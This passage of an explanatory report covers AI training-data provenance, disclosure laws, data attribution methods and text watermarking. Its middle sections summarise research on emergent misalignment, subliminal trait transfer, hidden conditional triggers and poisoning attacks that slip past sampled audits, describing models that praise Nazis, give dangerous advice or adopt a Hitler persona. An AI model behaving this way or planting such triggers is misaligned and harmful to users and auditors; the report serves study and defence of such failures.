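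Exact matching also fails when someone has changed a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which researchers renamed the variables in code and tried to find its source. OLMoTrace did better than a rival tool on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many other programs shared.

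Some methods estimate the causal effect of each training example on an output. *TRAK* (2023) does this using gradients. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on a set of abstracts and looked at facts that it got right only afterwards. Word matching found more of the abstracts that stated those facts than TRAK did. But the model got more of those facts wrong when it was retrained without TRAK's picks than without those from word matching. Ai2 settled for matching text because calculations like TRAK's become impractical with trillions of tokens.

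### Faults that outsiders found in open data

The best-known correction of an open dataset was to LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory investigated whether the dataset linked to child sexual abuse material in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

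Thiel used LAION's own scores for unsafe content to narrow the search, then compared the images with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so no one at Stanford had to look at the pictures. The check found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

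This is about as strong a case for open data as there is, because developers had used the list, the fingerprints were a suitable way to check for the images, and LAION could withdraw the list. The correction did not affect copies that other people had already downloaded or models already trained on the images. A developer that collects images privately avoids this kind of inspection, and its data may be no cleaner.

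Open records can also be wrong. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly ones that developers use for fine-tuning. They traced each dataset to its creators and compared the creators' terms with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and the error rate was above 50%. The errors often made the terms look more permissive than they were. A developer who copied a licence from one of these sites in good faith could easily publish a false record. The team released its corrected licences with a search tool.

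Ai2 points to three lines of outside research that needed Olmo's data as well as its weights:

- Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in clinical uses. They also examined whether the date at which a model claims its knowledge ends matches the information it really relies on.
- Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models appear to improve more than they have.
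- Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and MD Anderson Cancer Center searched the data to investigate how models reason about drug names.

The work on test questions shows most clearly what the data add. A model can get a high score because it has learned the subject or because it has seen a reworded version of the exam, and someone with only the weights would struggle to tell which. A researcher with the data can look for the reworded questions, and one with the checkpoints can see how scores change during training. These are discoveries about models and tests rather than repairs like LAION's, and even complete data do not show for certain how a model will behave.

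### How pirated books led to a settlement

Open records first drew attention to the pirated books in AI training. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser released Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. The research group EleutherAI added it to the Pile, an open training dataset, and documented where it came from. In February 2023 Meta named Books3 among the sources for its first LLaMA model. That summer the journalist Alex Reisner extracted identification numbers from the files and published the results in *The Atlantic*, which then put up a page where authors could search for their books.

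In a 2021 paper, Anthropic's researchers named the Pile as a source of training data. Three authors sued the company in August 2024, and the lawsuit forced it to hand over internal records, which revealed much more than the paper had. They showed that Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million pirated copies of books from two larger collections. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

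A developer could conclude that it should disclose less. Shen and colleagues argue that revealing sources invites copyright and privacy lawsuits, so breaking a disclosure law may be rational if the penalties are small. Meta's behaviour fits this argument, since five months after naming Books3 as a source, it described the Llama 2 data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Competition could also explain the change, because a list of sources helps rivals.

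But secrecy did not protect Anthropic, because the court could demand its records. The settlement depended on how the company had obtained the books, and a developer that buys or licenses its books has much less to fear from naming them. The case therefore probably discourages developers from disclosing what they have already collected, but gives them a reason to collect more carefully in future. If so, the developers that publish voluntarily will tend to be those with the least to hide, and people who want to know about the rest will need a way to force them to disclose.

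### Voluntary disclosure and its trend

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score developers on 100 indicators, including how they acquire data and what the data contain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 41, 4 points above the average in the first edition in 2023.

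The researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time. These changes explain some of the fall, but they don't seem to explain all of it. IBM rose to 95 under the stricter rules, while Meta dropped 29 points and Mistral 37. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

Companies tended to score poorly on training-data transparency in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 they did so again on both data acquisition and data properties. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque on four topics, including training data. Publishing weights does not guarantee transparency. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the others, but two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 overall.

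### The EU's compulsory summaries

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2027. Developers must fill in a six-page form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a "common minimal baseline". The form covers:

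- the developer, the model, and the types and rough amount of data
- the sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, material the developer collected from websites, user data and synthetic data (data that AI models generated)
- how the developer respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

The amounts are very rough. Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that, for text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is in the top band, and so is SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion weights. The answers about user data are more informative. OpenAI and Meta both answered yes, while the developers of Apertus, SmolLM3 and the Polish model Bielik answered no.

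In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the summaries by splitting the form into 242 checks, such as whether a developer gives a contact address. Each check scores 0, 0.5 or 1 and is weighted by importance. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score reflects how easily people can find and understand the information. The researchers judged usefulness themselves and did not watch copyright holders try to use the summaries.

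In January 2026, researchers searched for training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They graded four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. Microsoft answered the form's question about public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, reported 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December it had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. All six companies whose summaries were missing in January had published at least one. The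 lab was still looking for summaries of 46 other models that it believes need them, including Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

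Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded, only 11 got B+ or better for usefulness, nearly all of them from smaller developers. The law evidently got large companies to publish something, but it is often too vague to act on. In August the lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they had used. The form has a field for the websites a developer collected from directly, but no developer had listed them. An author cannot find out from such a summary whether a company copied a particular website.

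A good grade does not prove that the answers are accurate either, since, as Maynard notes, nobody outside the companies confirms them. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says the Commission will not audit the content of the data, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

Outsiders can sometimes prove a summary false. If a model reproduces long passages of a book that its developer denies using, those passages are evidence against the denial. A publisher can also plant a unique sentence in its pages and later test whether a model assigns that sentence an unusually high probability. Neither test can show that a summary is complete, because nobody can test for texts they haven't thought of. Shen and colleagues suggest research on a stronger check, in which the developer would publish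 a digital fingerprint of its data before training and later prove mathematically that every training step used only those data.

On 24 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published the form. Companies that fail to reply risk a fine.

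### California's law and the challenge to it

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the data's sources, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. An earlier draft required "a description". Shen and colleagues trace how legislators weakened the bill after companies objected, for instance by letting developers give a general range instead of the number of data points.

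There is no standard form, and the first disclosures varied. OpenAI posted a short document listing broad categories, such as public and partner data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. In it, Google acknowledged that the datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

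Enforcement also looks weak. The law puts no agency in charge, and Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general unfair-competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, less than Anthropic paid per book. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of a developer's failure to disclose, which is harder than showing that the developer copied their work.

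American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, can be inaccurate when nobody checks them. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling. Food labels are much easier to check than summaries of training data, because a laboratory can measure vitamins without the manufacturer's help.

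Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. In its complaint, xAI argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, and that the information would benefit competitors more than consumers.

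In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's training-data law while xAI's case against it continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California replied in July that the law covers only factual information that helps consumers choose a product, which courts treat as commercial speech and protect less strongly. CAIDP expected a decision by the end of the year in its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

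Both sides' arguments about consumers depend on how much detail the law requires. A page of broad categories is unlikely to give away a trade secret or to help anyone choose between two models. Competitors would also learn more from a list detailed enough to help an author or a translation office. xAI has meanwhile published a summary for its Grok 4.5 model in the EU, and the AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C for both transparency and usefulness.

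## Why known training data does not settle how a model behaves

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to disclose their complete training data. If the translation office had that data and enough staff to read every document, it could find pirated books, private letters and mistranslated deadlines. It would still often fail to predict how the model behaves, because a model can learn things from a dataset that no reader would notice in it.

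### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. No user had asked for the flaw, and no answer mentioned it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces worse behaviour elsewhere.

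Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Because the second control contains the same answers as the harmful dataset, someone who inspected only the code could not tell which of the two would cause broad misalignment.

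The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models did so in both of their training runs. Those two models each had over 200 billion weights.

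Training time mattered too. In five of the seven open-model runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that an unsafe persona spreads further when fine-tuning changes only the earlier layers than when it changes deeper ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but no longer did once the training answers were similar in length. The same examples can therefore misalign one model but not another, for reasons that a list of training data does not show.

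Harmless-looking data can also cause broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most down-voted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most up-voted ones, but the up-voted ones also caused some. Part of this may be because almost any narrow fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

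The classroom result has also needed revising. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the classroom dataset and got almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When they put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%, though for GPT-4o it was only 0.3%. So in GPT-4.1, the stated purpose had partly confined the misbehaviour to prompts that resembled the training data.

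Mixing in good data can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions normally, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Someone reading the training data would have easily spotted the poisoned recipes, but would probably have expected harmful answers only about cooking.

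### Traits with no visible trace

Reading is less help still when the text shows nothing wrong. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
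2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. In the best run with the model's standard system prompt, the student mentioned them in 50.4%.

Cloud's team found that the trait passed only between models that started from the same weights. Their explanation was that training one such model on the other's output makes it more like the other overall, including in ways the output doesn't show.

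Nief and colleagues thought the effect was fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter they trained and vanished when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights. It also nearly vanished, falling from 50.4% to 12.9%, when they removed the system prompt the student had seen in training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found a small model in which the trait did pass when they trained all the weights. They also showed that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. They measured how much more likely a student became to name the teacher's favourite animal, and compared this with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

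| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Some of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the teacher's frequencies. These lists passed on 40 to 92% of the effect in one family of small models and 5 to 36% in another. A statistician might notice that 347 appears too often in a dataset, but would have no way of knowing that the excess is linked to "wolf".

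Traits can pass between models through scores as well as through training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model sometimes picked up traits from the scores that a judging model gave to the student's answers, though the effect was inconsistent. A useful provenance record would therefore name the models that wrote or graded the training material, so that an auditor could examine them. The weights may also help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the change in the student's weights, without access to the data.

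### Harmless examples that add up

A later study by Betley's team, also from 2025, used facts that are harmless individually. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. A filter that judged each example separately would have little reason to remove these answers. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. The resulting model normally behaved like ChatGPT. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and asked for that format, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

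In a milder experiment from the same study, training on outdated bird names led GPT-4.1 to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, strengthened it by adding harmless data. They put the name Michael in front of 600 requests answered with outdated bird names. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B took on the nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. The rate rose to 71.9% when they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names.

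The same thing happened with lists of numbers. A teacher model told to speak only German wrote 5,000 number lists for Michael, and a student model trained on them never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists were added to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

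Clarke and colleagues suggest that training on the poisoned lists could link the German to either the name or the number task, because the two always occur together, and that it tends to favour the task. The test questions involve no number lists, so they don't reveal this link. In their account, adding the ordinary lists makes the name the better predictor of the German, because those lists contain the same task without the German teacher's influence. An auditor who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore clear the dataset and be wrong about a model trained on the full mixture.

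Even when a training dataset is simple, a sensible prediction of its effect on a model can be wrong. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples each. Terry predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both models' political answers shifted in similar ways, with no clear leaning. The models also became less coherent, so some of the shift may be noise.

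### What a sample can miss

Training data can run to billions of documents, so in practice an auditor reads only a sample. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a small, roughly fixed number of poisoned documents can affect models of different sizes, however much other data they train on. Those documents can therefore make up a smaller share of a larger corpus.

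Suppose 1,000 of the 3.2 billion documents used to train Ai2's largest Olmo model were poisoned. A random sample of 100,000 documents would miss all of them about 97% of the time. The same sample would still be very good for measuring common features of the data. If 5% of the documents were in Italian, it would almost always estimate that share at between 4.8% and 5.2%.

### Estimating what one example did

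Unlike OLMoTrace, an influence function estimates how a reply would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. Retraining once for every example is infeasible, so the method approximates the effect.

A model with a single weight shows how. Suppose it predicts how many days a letter takes to arrive, and its training data are three letters that took 2, 4 and 9 days. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 5. Without the slowest letter, it would be 3. An influence function reaches its estimate without retraining:

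1. Reduce the slowest letter's importance in training very slightly, and calculate how fast the prediction falls.
2. Assume that it keeps falling at that rate until the letter counts for nothing.

The result is 5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.7, a change in the right direction but too small. With 1,000 letters, the estimated and true changes would differ by only 0.1%.

For a language model, the influence of a training example z on an output q is

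influence = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

g(q) and g(z) are the gradients of the model's error on the output q and the example z, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A high score means training on z moves the weights in a direction that also makes q more likely.

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a seven-billion-weight model it would have 49 billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a compact approximation of H to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where any small change to the weights would increase the error, but developers usually stop training before that point.

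Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the method finds the right examples. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or fact. Even after removing most of the corpus from the search to save computation, they got very uneven results:

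- For sentences like "There are few cars", the share was as high as 86%.
- For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", it was at most 30%, although an ordinary word search scored 100%.
- For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, it was at most 26%.

Some of the misses were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But many sentences retrieved for a fact mentioned only half of it, such as Paris without France.

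It is harder to find the documents that taught a model a fact when many documents state it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts and tested whether several methods could find the documents that stated them. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for the method of Grosse and colleagues, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK. This was partly because the methods averaged over whole documents when only a few words mattered. Scoring just the most important words, with a different measure of error, raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

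Someone who can replay the training can make much better estimates. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step. They removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune a two-billion-weight model and retrained it. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the real effects, where 1 is perfect, while older methods did no better than guessing. The method needs a pass back through the whole training run for each output under study, as well as the exact order of the data and every other setting, so only a developer or the user of a very thoroughly documented open model could use it.

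### Proving which data the developer used

All of these methods assume that the declared data are the data that trained the model. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to describe their training data in general terms that nobody could verify, and the EU's summaries have not solved that problem.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a "Proof-of-Training-Data", any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. An older idea, proof of learning, shows what this involves. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer hands over a series of checkpoints, a list of the examples used between them, and the internal state of the training software. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the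 next, and rejects the proof if the resulting weights differ too much from the developer's checkpoint. Repeating every stretch would mean training the whole model again.

Choi and colleagues add checks that take less computation. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and so cannot try thousands of seeds and keep a convenient one. The verifier can also test whether the developer used the listed examples. A model temporarily fits an example unusually well just after training on it, so if a checkpoint does not show this effect for a listed example, the developer probably did not use it at that point in training. In experiments, these checks caught a wide range of cheating, including every known attack on proof of learning.

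The verifier still needs the data, the checkpoints and considerable computing power, and developers may refuse to share material that rivals would value. Omissions from the list are also harder to catch than false additions, because the verifier cannot test for the effect of a document it has never seen. Repeating a stretch of training might expose an omission if the missing documents changed the weights more than rounding differences between machines do. But if a supplier hid doctored examples in one stretch out of 1,000 and the verifier repeated 50 chosen at random, the check would miss that stretch 95% of the time.

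### Working back from a fault

Training-data records can be useful even when they do not predict a fault. Once someone has seen a model misbehave, the records can narrow the search for the cause, as they did when Anthropic traced Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language to mismatched training examples.

Emergent misalignment is hard to predict from training data, but it can be partly traced to that data afterwards. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely each example's gradient matched the gradients of those answers. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model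 but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. The scores can help decide which examples to examine first, though they are barely good enough for this with the Qwen model.

Reddy and colleagues also used the scores to clean a public fine-tuning dataset. Scoring all 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight high-end processors. They removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of a collection of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into harmful replies, and the success rate of one automated attack fell by up to 22%. This filtering worked better than having a language model judge the safety of each example. Many of the removed examples, such as arithmetic word problems, looked harmless.

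The method needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it cannot be used to find a fault that nobody has imagined. But if the translation office found its model leaving deadlines out of its translations, it could rank the letters in its fine-tuning archive by how closely they matched the faulty translations, remove the top few hundred, retrain, and check whether the new model included the deadlines.

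## How text watermarks work and what a detection shows

Ranking training examples helps once the translation office knows that its model left out a deadline. But the office may have only the faulty letter, with no record of whether the model or a human translator wrote it. If the model's output carries a watermark, the office may be able to use a detector to find out from the words alone.

### Where the pattern comes from

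Suppose a letter so far reads "Your appeal must reach us", and the model gives "within" a 75% probability of coming next and "inside" 25%. To pick the next token, the software normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "within" if it is below 0.75. The three best-known watermarks work at this step, so a developer can add one without retraining the model.

These watermarks all rely on a pseudorandom function, a calculation that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a number. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recalculate them later. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could tell from a list of the moves that they came from its digits.

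### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and favour the green one. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. Calculate a pseudorandom number from the key and the preceding token.
2. Use that number to divide the vocabulary into the two lists, for example half and half.
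3. Add a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities and pick a token at random as usual.

The lists change at every step, so "inside" may be green after one word and red after another. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes versions that choose the lists using several preceding tokens instead of one.

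With δ = 2, a green token's weight rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²) before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If a green and a red token are equally likely, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the green token starts at 1% and the red one at 99%, the green one rises only to about 7%. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices between tokens with similar probabilities. An earlier, stricter version banned red tokens completely, which could stop the software from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The softer version can also reduce quality, because it makes an unlikely green token about seven times as likely.

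To look for the watermark, a detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the prompt. If G of the T tokens are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. Here are the results for two texts in which 65% of the tokens are green, with half the vocabulary on the green list:

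| Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z | Chance of a score this high without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.24 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 40 | 26 | 20 | 1.90 | About 3 in 100 |

(The chances come from a bell-curve approximation. An exact count for the short text gives 4 in 100.)

Both texts have the same share of green tokens, but only the longer one is convincing evidence of a watermark. When a text is five times as long, the excess of green tokens is also five times as large, while chance variation grows only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An office that treated z = 1.90 as proof would wrongly flag 300 or 400 of every 10,000 short letters written by people.

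Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a detection threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text passes about three times in 100,000. They had an older model, OPT-1.3B, write marked 200-token continuations of news articles, and detected 98.4% of them. In most of the texts they missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating something it had memorised.

The false positive rate is calculated as if each token were an independent trial, but tokens in repeated phrases are not independent. If "due" happens to be green after "amount", a tax notice that mentions the "amount due" ten times gets ten green tokens from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once, which matters for an office whose letters are full of standard wording.

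### Aaronson's method

A few months earlier, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had described a watermark developed at OpenAI that does not change the odds of any word (*My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*). He explained the rule for choosing each token in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). A pseudorandom function takes the key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next token, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The software computes r^(1/p) for each candidate, where p is the probability the model gives it, and picks the candidate with the largest value.

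Suppose "within" has p = 0.75 and r = 0.6, and "inside" has p = 0.25 and r = 0.9. Their values are 0.6^(1/0.75) ≈ 0.51 and 0.9^(1/0.25) ≈ 0.66, so the software writes "inside". If r for "inside" were 0.8, its value would be 0.41 and the software would write "within", because an unlikely token needs an r close to 1 to be chosen.

A raffle shows why "within" still wins 75% of the time on average. "Within" gets three tickets and "inside" gets one, each ticket has a random number between 0 and 1, and the highest number wins. Each of the four tickets is equally likely to win, so "within" has a 75% chance. The highest of three random numbers has the same probability distribution as the cube root of one random number, so the raffle is equivalent to comparing r^(1/3) for "within" with r for "inside", where each word has its own random r. Raising both to the fourth power doesn't change which is larger,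 and gives r^(4/3) and r^4, the values in Aaronson's rule.

The same holds for any number of tokens. If a token has probability p, the chance that its value is at most x is x^p, so its probability density at x is p·x^(p−1). The chance that every other token's value is lower than x is x^(1−p), because the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p. Their product is p for every x between 0 and 1, so the token has the highest value with probability p.

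A detector with the key recalculates r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). It needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text averages more because the watermark favors tokens with a high r. In the example, "inside" has r = 0.9 and contributes 2.3.

Aaronson also proved how much text a detector needs. The answer depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is near zero when one token is almost certain. If α is the error rate that the detector's owner will accept, then

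tokens needed ∝ log(1/α) / (average entropy)²

Reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles the length of text needed, but halving the entropy quadruples it. Green-list watermarks also need much more text when the signal is weaker. If half the vocabulary is green, a text with 65% green tokens reaches z = 4 after about 180 tokens, while one with 55% needs 1,600.

In OpenAI's prototype text watermark, a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal that text was watermarked. OpenAI later decided not to release it (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*).

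Even a watermark that keeps the odds the same on average makes replies to repeated requests more alike if it uses one fixed key, because the same preceding words then always produce the same numbers. Aaronson suggested mixing in some ordinary randomness, which weakens the watermark.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google watermarks text from its Gemini models with SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. In a one-round tournament, the software draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities, and may draw the same token twice. A pseudorandom function gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, based on a watermarking key, the last four tokens and the candidate itself. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software breaks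 ties at random.

For the choice between "within" (75%) and "inside" (25%), there are four equally likely combinations of scores:

| Score of "within" | Score of "inside" | Chance that the software writes "within" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 93.75% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.25% |

In the third row, "within" loses only if both candidates are "inside", and the chance of that is 0.25² = 6.25%. In the fourth, it wins only if both are "within", and the chance of that is 0.75² = 56.25%. The average of the four rows is exactly 75%. With three candidates in the match, the average would be 72.7%. Dathathri and colleagues also offer a version with more than two candidates per match, which strengthens the watermark but somewhat reduces quality.

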